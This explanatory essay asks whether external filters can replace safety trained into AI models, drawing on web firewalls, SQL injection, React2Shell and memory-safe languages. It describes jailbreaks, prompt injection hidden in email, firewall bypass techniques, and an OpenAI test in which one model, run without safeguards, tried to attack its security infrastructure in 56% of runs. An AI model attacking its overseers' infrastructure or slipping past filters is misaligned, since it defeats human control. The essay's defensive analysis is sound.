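# Can external filters substitute for safety trained into an AI model?

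## What is the difference between filtering a system and making it safe?

An external filter is a component outside a program or an AI model that inspects what goes in or comes out and can block it. The other way to protect a system is to change the system itself so that a dangerous input no longer does damage. People who run websites have chosen between the two, or used both, for more than twenty years. Companies that build AI models now face a similar choice between putting filters around a model and training it to decline harmful tasks and behave well. Most do some of each, so it is unclear how much protection either would provide alone.

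### A login form with a flaw

On a login page, a visitor types a name and a password. The website puts the name into a command written in SQL, the usual language for querying databases, and the database looks for a matching account. A careless developer builds that command by joining pieces of text:

`"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + typed_name + "'"`

The database receives a single string, and nothing in it marks where the developer's text stops and the visitor's begins. A visitor who types a piece of SQL in place of a name can therefore rewrite the command, for example so that its condition holds for every account in the table. This is SQL injection. CISA and the FBI, in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), trace it to the "co-mingling of database queries and user-supplied data", and warn that attackers use it to steal, alter or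 delete what the database holds. (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.)

One response is to put a web application firewall in front of the site. OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, describes it in *Web Application Firewall* as a set of rules applied to the traffic between visitors and a web application. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of such a rule, which takes a certain action if a certain field of the request contains a certain value. Its example blocks any request whose input field contains "DROP TABLE", the SQL for deleting a table. The firewall parses the request, extracts the field and compares it with the pattern. If they match, it blocks the request and logs it. Otherwise it passes the request to the login form, whose code is still as vulnerable as before.

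The source fix changes the form's own code:

`"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"`

The program now defines the command first, with a question mark in place of the name, and supplies the visitor's text separately. Because the command's structure is already fixed, the database can only use the text as a value to compare. With queries in this style, according to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, "the database will always distinguish between code and data". If an attacker enters a fragment of SQL, the database searches for a user whose name is that fragment.

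A customer called O'Brien shows the difference well. The apostrophe has a special meaning in SQL, so one quick firewall rule is to block every apostrophe in the field. That stops the simplest attacks and also locks out O'Brien. The rewritten query looks O'Brien up like anyone else. It involves no judgement about whether a piece of text looks hostile, so there is no judgement to get wrong. (It also does nothing about a stolen password. A source fix removes one class of flaw and leaves the others.)

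Some filters do much better than the apostrophe rule. OWASP's *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* describes a real flaw in a WordPress shopping plugin, where the vulnerable field should only hold a number. A rule that accepts only digits nearly closes the hole. But the rule's author has to know what legitimate input looks like, and names, passwords and ordinary prose don't follow such a simple pattern.

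A firewall rule of this kind, aimed at one known flaw, is called a virtual patch. OWASP prefers correcting the source code, and treats a virtual patch as a temporary measure until that is done, or as an option for owners who can't change the code because another company wrote it. OWASP says that halving the exposure in ten minutes is better than eliminating it in two days. An organisation can also do both, applying the virtual patch first and correcting the code afterwards.

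### The same choice around an AI model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns a prompt into an answer by calculating with billions of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers. An external filter for such a model is called a guardrail and is usually a smaller AI classifier that reads prompts, answers or both.

An input filter checks the prompt before the model answers. An output filter checks the answer, often as the model produces it, and can cut it off midway. An exchange classifier judges the prompt and answer together, since an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful in response to that prompt. An activation probe examines the model's internal activity instead of its text. When a filter flags something, refusal is one possible response. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists others,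 including ending the session and sending the exchange to a human reviewer.

*Anomaly Scoring*, part of the manual for the Core Rule Set (CRS), a free collection of firewall rules that many products build on, notes that by the time a web firewall blocks a response, the application has already carried out the request. Output filters for AI have the same limit. This hardly matters for a chatbot, because the answer is all it produces. But a filter for an AI agent that sends email or runs code has to check each action before it happens.

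Safety training changes the model's weights. After its first round of training, on huge amounts of text, a model has no built-in habit of refusing anything. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual ways of giving it one. Developers write example requests with the replies they want, including refusals, and adjust the weights until the model imitates them. They also have people compare pairs of answers, turn those preferences into a reward signal, and adjust the weights to favour answers that earn more reward. In a newer variant, another AI grades the answers against written principles. Afterwards, the model refuses the same harmful prompt even with no filter in the system.

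However, the Forum notes that current safety training changes surface behaviour "without altering underlying model capabilities". Jailbreaks are possible because the right prompt may draw out knowledge that remains in the weights. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system to get past its safeguards, whether trained or external. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, are most concerned with the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biological weapons. Someone planning an attack needs many answers, so a jailbreak that yields only one is far less useful.

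A June 2026 product launch shows that filters and a model's trained safety are separate layers. Anthropic released one model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers around it, which it describes as "separate AI systems". It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic expected the same level of good or bad conduct from both.

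Firewall vendors have noticed the resemblance and sell to both markets. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for roughly a fifth of the web, first offered its AI filter as a trial. Radwan and Deschamps, in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, explain that the filter runs each prompt through Llama Guard, a guardrail model from Meta, and lets customers write familiar firewall rules, such as blocking any prompt judged unsafe. It works in front of any company's model and requires no change to the application. If the analysis takes longer than two seconds, the filter goes ahead with whatever checks have finished. The product had left its trial phase by March 2026 and still used Cloudflare's existing firewall rules engine, according to *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026). The same announcement acknowledges that a banking site has a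 fixed set of operations to permit or forbid, whereas an application that accepts ordinary language has none, so rules like the digits-only one mostly can't be used to protect it.

### Two ways for a filter to be wrong

A false positive is a harmless request or answer that a filter blocks. A false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Most filters produce a score for each input, *s*, and block when the score reaches a threshold, *t*. The two error rates are then

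- false positive rate = the probability that *s* ≥ *t*, given that the input is harmless;
- false negative rate = the probability that *s* < *t*, given that the input is harmful.

Lowering the threshold *t* makes the filter stricter, which never raises the false negative rate and never lowers the false positive rate. Both rates could be zero only if every harmful input scored higher than every harmless one, but in practice the scores overlap.

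A firewall using the Core Rule Set adds points for each rule that a request matches, five for a critical rule and fewer for minor ones, and by default blocks the request at five points. Suppose an operator raises the threshold to ten because users complain about blocked requests. More than fifty rules cover SQL injection, so a real attack of that type can easily score fifteen or twenty and still be blocked. A rare attack that matches only one critical rule scores five and now gets through. An operator who tested the new setting only with SQL injection would not notice that it misses these rarer attacks.

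Operators can also change how many rules are active. CRS's *Paranoia Levels* describes four settings, from one that hardly ever raises a false alarm to one that detects nearly every possible attack but also flags a lot of legitimate traffic. It warns that an operator who never tunes away the false alarms may end up switching off the rule set completely.

AI guardrails face the same arithmetic. In an early round of tests, Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, and only then measured how hard the system was to break. That is the right order, because any filter can stop every attack by blocking everything, so a figure for attacks stopped means little without the refusal rate. Even 0.1% comes to a thousand refusals in every million harmless conversations. Anthropic tuned Fable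 5's filters much more cautiously than that, and accepted that they would catch harmless requests. In the week of the launch, a journalist's question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

Moving a filter's threshold only exchanges one error for the other: letting harmful content through or blocking harmless content. To reduce both, a developer needs a classifier that distinguishes harmful from harmless content more accurately. Safety training has a similar problem, since a model can learn to refuse too much, including ordinary medical questions. A better model can reduce both errors here too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones.

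### Three threats

"Making AI safe" covers at least three different problems, and a filter stands in a different relation to each.

In the simplest case, a user wants harmful help, say with a weapon or a cyberattack. The adversary is the user, who writes the prompt and can try again after every refusal. Jailbreaks fall under this case. The filter can check both the request and the answer, however well the user has disguised them.

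In prompt injection, the user is honest and the hostile text comes from elsewhere. For example, someone asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains instructions meant for the assistant. A filter that checked only what the user typed would find nothing wrong. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt and then trust the result as if a firm boundary separated them. Current language models enforce no such boundary. The careless login form has the same flaw, but parameterised queries fix it by keeping data separate from commands, and language models have no equivalent yet.

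The remaining threat is that the model itself acts badly, without any hostile person involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rightly treats this separately from misuse. After AI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, compromised a third party's systems, OpenAI built a simulation in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. A filter has to read the model's reasoning and actions to catch such conduct, because the prompt is harmless.

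An agent that copies a customer database to an unknown server may be doing what its user asked, following a planted instruction, or pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. These three cases can look identical from outside. A filter that recognised the transfer as harmful would block it in all of them.

### Three meanings of "substitute"

The question of whether filters can substitute for safety training also bundles together claims of very different strength:

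1. Replacement: a model with no safety training, behind good filters, is as safe as a well-trained one.
2. Compensation: the model's training is weak, and filters bring the risk down to about where good training would have put it.
3. Backup: filters catch some of what slips past good training, but cannot rescue a system whose training is poor.

The claim that filters can replace trained safety is the easiest to refute. It fails if one serious kind of harm gives a filter nothing to detect, or if there is a setting in which nobody can keep the filter in place.

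How well a filter compensates for gaps in safety training depends on whether the two layers fail on the same attacks. Suppose that safety training lets through 10% of attacks and that a filter tested by itself also misses 10%. If the failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the disguises that fool the model also fool the filter, 10% still get through and the filter has added nothing. Testing each layer separately would give the same results in both cases, so distinguishing them requires testing the whole system.

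The backup view is closest to how developers describe their own practice. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) finds that they are adopting defence in depth, which means using several imperfect defences so that an attack must get past all of them. OpenAI writes that its monitoring safeguards "cannot replace good alignment of our models as capabilities increase", but it is referring to models that act badly on their own. Anthropic relies much more on filters against users who want help with hacking, since it made Fable 5's classifiers a condition of releasing the model to the public. A developer could consistently hold the backup view of misbehaving models and the compensation view of misuse.

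## How well have web application firewalls protected flawed software?

### From request to verdict

A web application firewall usually runs as a reverse proxy, a server that receives every request meant for a website and forwards the ones it accepts. Its early checks depend little on the content of the request. According to Bod (2026), the firewall drops traffic from blocked addresses and countries, from clients it recently banned for suspicious behaviour, and from anyone who sends too many requests too quickly. It also considers the sender's reputation, such as whether the address belongs to a known botnet. These checks stop a lot of crude automated traffic.

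The firewall then has to parse whatever is left. A web request arrives as one long run of text. Its headers give the format of the body, which may hold several fields and may be encoded or compressed. The firewall uses the headers to split the body into fields, decodes them, and runs the standard rules on the result, followed by the operator's own. Depending on the matches, or on their total score in products that use points, it lets the request through, blocks it, gives the client a puzzle such as a CAPTCHA, or only logs it for later review.

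Whether a piece of SQL is dangerous depends on what the application does with it, but the firewall can examine only the request, so it can block harmless ones. Suppose a programmer asks on a forum why a database command isn't working and pastes the command into the message. The firewall splits the form into a title and a message, finds enough SQL in the message to reach its threshold, and blocks the post, although the forum would only have stored the message as text and displayed it.

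Inspection also delays every request, so vendors cap how much of the body the firewall reads. Bod lists caps from 8 kilobytes to a gigabyte, depending on the product. Unless the operator blocks requests over the cap, the rest of the body reaches the application uninspected, which mattered a great deal in December 2025.

### Two readings of the same request

A firewall's rules can only be as good as its parsing. If the firewall and the application split a request in different places, the rules check text that the application ignores and miss text that it acts on. This is called a parsing discrepancy, and it can happen even when neither program has a bug in the ordinary sense. Similarly, a British reader and an American reader can take the date 03/04/2026 as 3 April and March 4 without either misreading it.

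*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) described the problem for an older kind of filter, the network intrusion detection system, which copies the packets of data crossing a network and searches the copies for signs of attack. The monitor has to predict how the receiving machine will treat each packet, and often it can't. Some machines discard a packet whose checksum (a number that reveals damaged data) is wrong, while others accept it. A machine that has run out of memory discards packets it would normally accept, and a monitor elsewhere on the network has no easy way to detect this.

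An attacker can exploit the difference in two ways, which Ptacek and Newsham call insertion and evasion. In insertion, the attacker sends a packet that the monitor accepts but the target discards. If the monitor is searching for the word "attack", a packet containing an extra letter can make it read "attxack" while the target still receives "attack". In evasion, the target accepts a packet that the monitor discards, so the monitor misses part of the data. Ptacek and Newsham tested their methods on four of the most popular products of the day, and all four were vulnerable to every class of attack. They concluded that the whole approach was "fundamentally flawed", because "there isn't enough information on the wire" to determine what is happening on the receiving machines.

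If a passive monitor crashes, the network keeps running without protection, which is called failing open. A good firewall fails closed, meaning that if it crashes, it blocks all traffic until someone restores it. Cloudflare's AI filter partly fails open because it limits analysis to two seconds.

A web firewall is in a better position than the monitors of 1998 because it sits in the path of the traffic and can block or rewrite a request before the application receives it. This removes much of the low-level ambiguity, but web content adds plenty more, because the common formats have long specifications, obsolete features that some software still supports, and many independent implementations. Hacktron's *$170k in Bypasses*, by a team that earns bounties for getting past firewalls, argues that generic products nearly always miss something because "they do not have the exact context of how your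 backend parses requests".

Akhavani and colleagues tried to find how many such discrepancies exist in current products. They started with simple attacks that all five firewalls in their study blocked. A program called a fuzzer then made small changes only to the packaging around the attacks, such as the headers, the separators between fields and the format declarations. It generated 373,670 requests and sent them through the firewalls, in their default settings, to small test applications built on six web frameworks (a list elsewhere in the paper has seven). A request counted as a bypass only if the firewall passed it and the application then recovered the attack intact. The second condition matters because firewalls often pass malformed requests that no application can read. Counting those could have made more than half of the altered requests look like successes.

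Discarding changes that made no difference left 1,207 bypasses: 557 used JSON, a common format for exchanging data, 351 used multipart forms, the format for uploading files, and 299 used XML, an older data format. The techniques fall into 24 classes, and the total counts each pairing of a firewall with a framework separately. The number of separate holes is therefore smaller than 1,207, and dividing 1,207 by 373,670 would not give a failure rate.

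The paper contradicts itself about AWS WAF, Amazon's firewall. The abstract reports bypasses of five firewalls, including AWS WAF. But the table of tested products marks AWS WAF as not bypassed, and a later passage cites "the lack of successful bypasses against AWS WAF" as evidence that careful parsing works. The detailed results therefore show bypasses of only four of the five.

To see whether flaws in firewall parsing would matter on real websites, researchers took 100 popular sites and excluded about half for practical reasons, such as pages in other languages. More than 90% of the rest accepted the same form in either of two encodings, so an attacker can choose whichever one the firewall parses worse.

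Their remedy is HTTP-Normalizer, a proxy that goes in front of the firewall. It parses each request strictly by the published standard, drops optional and obsolete parts, and writes out a clean version that the firewall and the application are less likely to interpret differently. It rejects anything it can't parse. According to the abstract, the proxy normalised or blocked every bypass in the study, but the test behind this claim covered only 63 bypasses, from the twelve multipart classes. The proxy rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. The tool does not yet handle JSON or XML, which account for 856 of the 1,207 bypasses.

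Even so, the approach looks right, and AWS's result suggests that a commercial product can largely implement it. The obstacle is compatibility, because real programs send requests that don't fully follow the standard. Customers expect those requests to work and will complain to a vendor that rejects them. Google paid the researchers a bounty for their report, Cloudflare said it was working on a fix, and Microsoft was already moving customers from the affected rules to a newer set.

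A firewall can parse requests well and still have weak rules. *Bypassing WAFs for Fun and JS Injection with Parameter Pollution* (Mendes, 2025) reports a test of 17 firewall configurations by Ethiack, a security testing company. Ethiack had found a flaw in a client's application that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, but a strict firewall protected the application. Mendes wrote three attacks on a flaw of this type. The simplest got past three of the 17 configurations (17.6%), a more elaborate one got past nine, and the most elaborate got past 12 (70.6%). The elaborate attacks were split across several fields, each harmless alone, which some web frameworks join together. AWS WAF's parsing had held up best in the other study, but three of the five rule sets tested on it here missed even the simplest attack.

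Five configurations blocked all three attacks. Ethiack then tested them with an automated hacking agent, which bypassed four, one of them in 30 seconds. Only Google's firewall, with every rule at maximum sensitivity, blocked the agent. Mendes gives no false positive rates, so we can't tell whether that setting would be practical for a busy site. The percentages also come from only three attacks of one type, written by a company that sells such testing. They show that a competent attacker can often get through, but they don't establish a general failure rate of 70%.

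### What tuning adds

Most of the firewalls in these tests were running on default settings, and defenders of the technology can fairly reply that nobody should run one that way. Holm and Ekstedt (2013), in *Estimates on the effectiveness of web application firewalls against targeted attacks*, asked 49 experts how much difference better management would make. The imagined attacker was a professional penetration tester, someone whom companies pay to break into their systems, with a week to prepare. The experts considered four conditions:

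- an experienced operator monitors the firewall;
- an experienced professional tuned it;
- the tuning involved significant effort;
- the person tuning it used an automated testing tool.

Each of the four conditions could hold or not, which gives 16 scenarios. The median estimate was that the firewall would prevent 80% of injection attacks with all four in place and 25% with none.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the three tuning conditions, and the operator added little. This makes sense because an attack that gets past the rules usually raises no alarm, so the operator has nothing to respond to.

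These estimates are expert opinions from thirteen years ago. The study pooled them by giving more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers, which helps, but the ordering of the scenarios still deserves more trust than the percentages. If 80% is roughly right, it's a respectable result against a professional with a week to work. But it's a poor reason to leave a flaw unfixed in a database that holds every customer's details, since one successful attack is enough to take them all. Tuning the firewall also requires learning what each field should contain, which is a fair part of the work of fixing the application.

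### Virtual patches in an emergency

Most attackers run somebody else's script against millions of addresses and move on when it fails. A firewall that blocks the common form of an attack stops nearly all of them, and its operator can add a new rule far faster than thousands of separate companies can update their software.

Log4Shell, in December 2021, showed why this use of firewalls is valuable. The flaw was in Log4j, a library that many Java programs use to write their logs. Anyone who got a certain kind of text into a log could make the server fetch and run the attacker's code. Many organisations did not know which of their programs contained the library, so they could not patch quickly, and firewall vendors rushed out rules in the meantime. Attackers soon rewrote the text in forms that the early rules missed, and the vendors had to keep revising them. The first fix to Log4j itself was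 also incomplete, and the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the library, had to release another within days.

React2Shell, a flaw in React reported four years later, is much better documented. React is a library for building websites, and Vercel maintains Next.js, a framework built on it. On 29 November 2025 the researcher Lachlan Davidson told Meta, React's original developer, that a single request, with no login, could make a server run an attacker's code. The flaw scored ten out of ten for severity. Meta and Vercel alerted the big firewall operators before telling the public. Cloudflare (2025) had a blocking rule in place for all its customers by 5 p.m. GMT on 2 December, the day before the announcement, and saw no attempted exploit between then and the announcement. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, credits the coordination with "a meaningful security benefit"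 from the moment the flaw became public.

The sites needed this protection because attacks began quickly and patching was slower. Amazon's threat analysts saw groups linked to the Chinese state trying to exploit the flaw within hours, according to Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025). Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports 582 million hits on its rules between 3 and 11 December, peaking at 12.7 million in one hour. Cloudflare later put the total for the first 11 days at more than a billion. On 8 December, the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for exposed systems, still found vulnerable code on 644,000 domains, according to The Stack's *React2Shell exploits are going wild and even Microsoft is struggling*.

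The number of hits overstates the number of break-ins prevented, because scanners try every address they can find, whether or not it runs React. Some of the busiest tools in Cloudflare's data carry the names of security companies and corporate security teams, who were presumably checking for the flaw. Nobody knows how many of the billion requests would have done damage, but with hundreds of thousands of vulnerable domains online, it was surely a lot.

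The rules lasted less than a day against people who understood the flaw well. Sylvie Mayer, who worked on the discovery with Davidson, writes on sylvie.fyi that the two of them tried their exploit on the day of the announcement, on sites that offered rewards for reporting flaws, and found that Cloudflare and others were blocking it. They spent about ten hours trying to rewrite the exploit to get past Cloudflare's rule, without much success. Then Mayer remembered that firewalls inspect requests only up to a certain length. An oversized request got through that night, and the pair reported the method to Cloudflare.

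The first genuine public exploit appeared about 30 hours after the announcement. Mayer is fairly sure that a firewall sped this up. Amazon had published its blocking rules, and people working alongside the exploit's author said the rules gave them a big clue. A virtual patch has to describe the attack it blocks, so publishing one also gives attackers a hint. Source patches have the same drawback, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. Within days, according to the security company Miggo, attackers were using oversized requests to get past the major vendors' firewalls.

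Vercel offered $50,000 for each new way past its firewall so that it could find bypasses before attackers used them. CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* reports that more than 116 researchers took part and that Vercel paid $1 million for 20 techniques. (Mayer counts 23.) In *Playing Cat and Mouse with WAF*, maple3142 and Ginoah describe ten bypasses they found, five of which relied on parsing discrepancies. This is the same weakness as in 1998, and the firewall had it even though its makers knew the exact attack in advance and had worked with React's developers on the rules.

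Twenty holes in about a week is a lot, but finding them took skilled people working very long hours for a great deal of money, and Vercel closed the holes quickly. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) reports 20 firewall updates in 48 hours and more than six million blocked attempts against sites running vulnerable versions. The six million figure is stronger evidence than Cloudflare's billion, because each attempt targeted a site with the flaw.

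Vercel also had a second defence, on the machines that run its customers' code, and says data from it shows that the firewall was "extraordinarily effective". Vercel has an obvious interest in that conclusion. On 4 December, Mayer got past the firewall of a Vercel-hosted site and found that the exploit then worked, despite Vercel's assurances of further protection. Still, using a second layer to count the attacks that the first one missed is the right way to measure a filter, since the firewall's own logs contain only what it caught.

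Some attacks succeeded. By mid-December, the security company Palo Alto Networks had confirmed more than 60 affected organisations, according to CyberScoop. It's unclear how many had a firewall.

The companies that ran the filters did not tell customers to rely on them. Cloudflare wrote that "network-level protection is not a substitute for remediation at the source". Vercel's *React2Shell Security Bulletin* (2025) warned that firewall rules "cannot guarantee protection against all possible variants of an attack". AWS (2025) updated its rules but still told customers to install the patched versions immediately. F5, which sells firewalls, puts more emphasis on their value as "critical, rapid mitigation" when exploit code is public and patches are not yet widely installed. React2Shell supports that claim, which is about the first days of an emergency.

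Cloudflare also runs customers' code on a service called Workers, where React applications were immune even in vulnerable versions. Mayer attributes this to the software that runs them, which lacks a JavaScript feature the exploit needed, so the attack would fail however the attacker disguised the request.

### Flaws that a rule can't describe

React2Shell was unusually well suited to firewall filtering because the attack required a strange-looking request. In May 2026 the developers of React and Next.js released fixes for another 13 flaws, and this time Vercel added no firewall rules. Vercel said the flaws "cannot be reliably blocked at the WAF layer" and that patching was "the only complete mitigation".

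Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) assesses the same flaws individually. Cloudflare's existing rules covered one that let attackers overload a server. The company was still investigating whether a rule could "safely and effectively" block another, which let visitors bypass an application's access checks. It considered several others impossible to block with a firewall and advised customers not to rely on a firewall alone.

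Access checks show the difficulty. When a visitor asks for a page that only an administrator should see, the request may contain nothing suspicious. It's wrong because of who sent it, and the application, not the firewall, keeps track of who may see what. A firewall rule could block every request of that form, but then the administrator couldn't open the page either.

Firewalls still have some use. In November 2026, when a widely used login library needed 12 security fixes, Vercel's *Security Bulletins* advised that its firewall protections "reduce exposure but do not replace patching". Cloudflare has argued that the architecture around a flaw matters more than the speed of the patch, though by architecture it means much more than a firewall. The Workers episode is some evidence for Cloudflare's argument.

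### What the filter costs

On 5 December 2025, two days after the React2Shell announcement, part of Cloudflare's network failed for about 25 minutes. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. Security Boulevard and Cloudflare both linked the outage to the company's React2Shell response. No attacker caused it. Cloudflare was raising the amount of each request that its firewall reads to one megabyte, the most that Next.js accepts by default, so that attackers couldn't hide an attack beyond the part the firewall read. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers switched it off. That change triggered a years-old bug in the code that runs the firewall's rules, and the affected servers began returning errors instead of web pages.

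In Ptacek and Newsham's terms, the firewall failed closed. Sites that had already patched React or had never used it went down with the rest. According to Miggo, Cloudflare later lowered the reading limit again because the higher limit produced too many false positives.

A similar accident happened earlier, in July 2019, when a single badly written firewall rule overloaded the processors on Cloudflare's servers worldwide and took its customers' sites offline for about half an hour. These accidents are more likely in emergencies, because a virtual patch has to go out fast to be useful, and a company that pushes a change to its whole network within minutes has little time to notice a mistake.

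A web application firewall is itself software, so it can have the same flaws it is meant to block. In July 2025 Fortinet disclosed that its firewall, FortiWeb, was vulnerable to SQL injection by attackers who had not logged in. In November it disclosed another flaw, which let outsiders create administrator accounts on the device. Attackers exploited both, and CISA added them to its list of flaws known to be exploited. Both flaws were in the firewall's management interface, which gave attackers a new way in if it was exposed to the public internet. Owners who kept it off the public internet were much safer.

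### The payment card rule

Card companies require businesses that handle payment cards to follow a security standard called the PCI DSS. From the middle of 2008, a business could meet one of the standard's requirements for web applications by having specialists review its custom code for common vulnerabilities, or it could instead install an application firewall in front of the application.

A code review finds flaws, which somebody then has to correct, whereas a firewall leaves them in place. But installing a firewall was often quicker, and it could satisfy the requirement without anyone reviewing the code. Holm and Ekstedt's estimates suggest that a business that installed a firewall and then left it alone might have stopped a quarter of attacks by a professional.

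Later versions of the standard loosened the choice, letting businesses undergo a yearly security assessment instead of using a firewall. Version 4.0, published in 2022, ended this choice on 31 March 2025. Businesses must now have an automated system that continually detects and prevents attacks on their public web applications, which in practice usually means a firewall. They must also review their custom software for vulnerabilities before release and install critical security patches within a month.

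## What has fixing flaws at the source achieved?

The other duties in the payment card standard, reviewing code and installing patches, both deal with flaws one at a time. The patch for React2Shell fixed only that flaw. The developers of React and Next.js had to fix 13 more the following May, and site owners who installed the React2Shell patch could not tell from it how many flaws were left.

A parameterised query is a broader repair because it protects its part of the program against every SQL injection, including attacks nobody has invented yet. If every query in the program is parameterised, there are no SQL injection flaws left to look for.

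Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, describes the difference in terms of invariants, which are properties that hold whatever a user or an attacker does. *Secure by Design at Google* (Kern, 2024) gives an invariant that prevents SQL injection. Wherever the program queries its database, and whatever the input, the command consists only of trusted text, and anything else is passed as a value. A patch makes this true in one place. Telling developers to use parameterised queries and having a reviewer check makes it true in most places, but an attacker needs only one that somebody forgot.

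Kern compares this to an extension cord with a plug on both ends. It would carry electricity, but anyone who plugged in the wall end first would be holding live prongs. The manufacturer could add a warning label, or it could put a socket on one end so that the order wouldn't matter.

### Why nothing has to recognise the attack

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is the equivalent of SQL injection for web pages. Web pages use HTML, in which `<` starts a tag, and some tags contain scripts that the browser runs. If a forum copies a visitor's comment straight into its page, a script in the comment will run in every reader's browser and can do whatever that reader can do on the site.

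The remedy is escaping, which means that the forum's program replaces `<` with the code `&lt;`. Browsers display this code as a less-than sign and never treat it as the start of a tag. A post that says "I <3 this forum" appears as written, and a post that contains a script appears as text instead of running. The program can accept both posts without having to tell them apart.

Escaping by hand is unreliable, though. The rules differ depending on whether the text goes in a paragraph, a link or a script, and a large application may have hundreds of places where a mistake lets a script in. Kern's *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) points out that a developer working on the page often can't tell whether another part of the system has already cleaned the text. With automatic escaping, the software that assembles the page works out where each piece of text is going and applies the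 right rule every time.

Memory errors are a different kind of flaw with a similar fix. In C and C++, the programmer has to keep track of memory. A program may set aside room for 100 characters and then copy in 200, overwriting whatever is stored next to that space. Or it may keep using a block of memory after releasing it. Kern describes a developer who adds a line to release memory that seems to be no longer needed, unaware that code elsewhere in the program still uses it. Attackers can use such mistakes to take control of a program. Java and Go release memory automatically once nothing refers to it. Rust has rules about which part of a program owns each piece of memory, and its compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) rejects code that breaks them.

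None of these repairs includes a description of an attack. A source fix changes how the application reads its input, so the parsing discrepancies that undermine firewalls can't arise. Anyone who cites this record in support of safety training has to show that training also removes ambiguity in how the model reads its input, and doesn't just make the model better at spotting attacks.

### Google's record on injection

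Google's tools enforce these techniques, so developers don't have to remember to use them. Its internal database tools accept queries only as a special type of value called TrustedSqlString, not as ordinary text. Developers can create such a value from text written in the program itself or from other trusted sources, but the tools provide no way to add a visitor's text to it. If a developer tries, the program fails to build. Google has a similar type for HTML.

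About ten years before Kern's paper, Google was finding tens of XSS flaws a year in each large application such as Gmail. By 2024, the count across all applications built on its safe frameworks was in the low single digits. Nobody had ever reported one in the web version of Google Photos. SQL injection had become "essentially a nonissue" in Google's internal code. The remaining XSS flaws came partly from old components that Google had exempted from the rules pending a rewrite.

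These are Google's figures about itself, and *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* gives no year-by-year counts. Google's security improved in other ways over the same decade, so the frameworks may not explain the whole drop. But it's hard to see what else would take a large application from dozens of XSS flaws a year to almost none. Google also pays outsiders who report such flaws, so the low count is unlikely to mean that nobody looked.

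Once the frameworks existed, they took modest effort to maintain, with a small team of security engineers supporting many thousands of developers. To check whether an application is safe from injection, an expert can examine the framework and skip most of the application, which matters when the code runs to hundreds of millions of lines. *Safe Coding*, a later Google paper, describes the same arrangement, in which experts review a few small components that do risky things and the compiler checks that the rest of the code does none of them.

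### Memory errors in Android

Google's phone system, Android, contains a great deal of old C and C++, and rewriting it all would take years. It turned out that Google didn't need to. According to Google (2024), most flaws are in new or recently changed code, because people keep finding and fixing the ones in old code. If a flaw survives for λ years on average, the share of flaws still present after *t* years is

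e^(−*t*/λ)

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, as Google saw in Android and the Chrome browser, five-year-old code has about 14% of its original flaws left, or 7.4 times fewer than new code. With the lifetimes from a large study of open-source software, the factor is 3.4.

A team that writes only its new code in a memory-safe language prevents most new memory flaws, and the old ones gradually disappear. Google simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to switch its new code to a safe language. Memory flaws fell sharply by the end, even though there was more unsafe code than at the start.

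Android's developers began favouring memory-safe languages around 2019, when memory errors accounted for 76% of its vulnerabilities. The share stayed above 70% through 2021 but was down to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the share didn't shrink just because other flaws became more common. Google expected 36 memory vulnerabilities for the whole of 2024.

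A sceptic might object to treating the decay formula as a law of nature, and the objection has some merit because the formula covers only flaws that somebody eventually found.

 Old code that nobody has examined closely will look cleaner than it is, and AI tools are now examining a lot of old code.

Android has about five million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is around 1,000 per million. The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because the Rust code is newer and people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if Google had found only a tenth of the vulnerabilities in the Rust code, their density would still be about 500 times lower than in C and C++.

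That one flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library, and Google fixed it before any public release. Rust lets programmers suspend some of its checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which an operating system needs to deal with hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. Even without the fix, attackers couldn't have exploited the flaw on phones with Android's default memory allocator, which puts protected areas around large blocks of memory so that writing past the end crashes the program. Google has kept such safeguards alongside the safer language.

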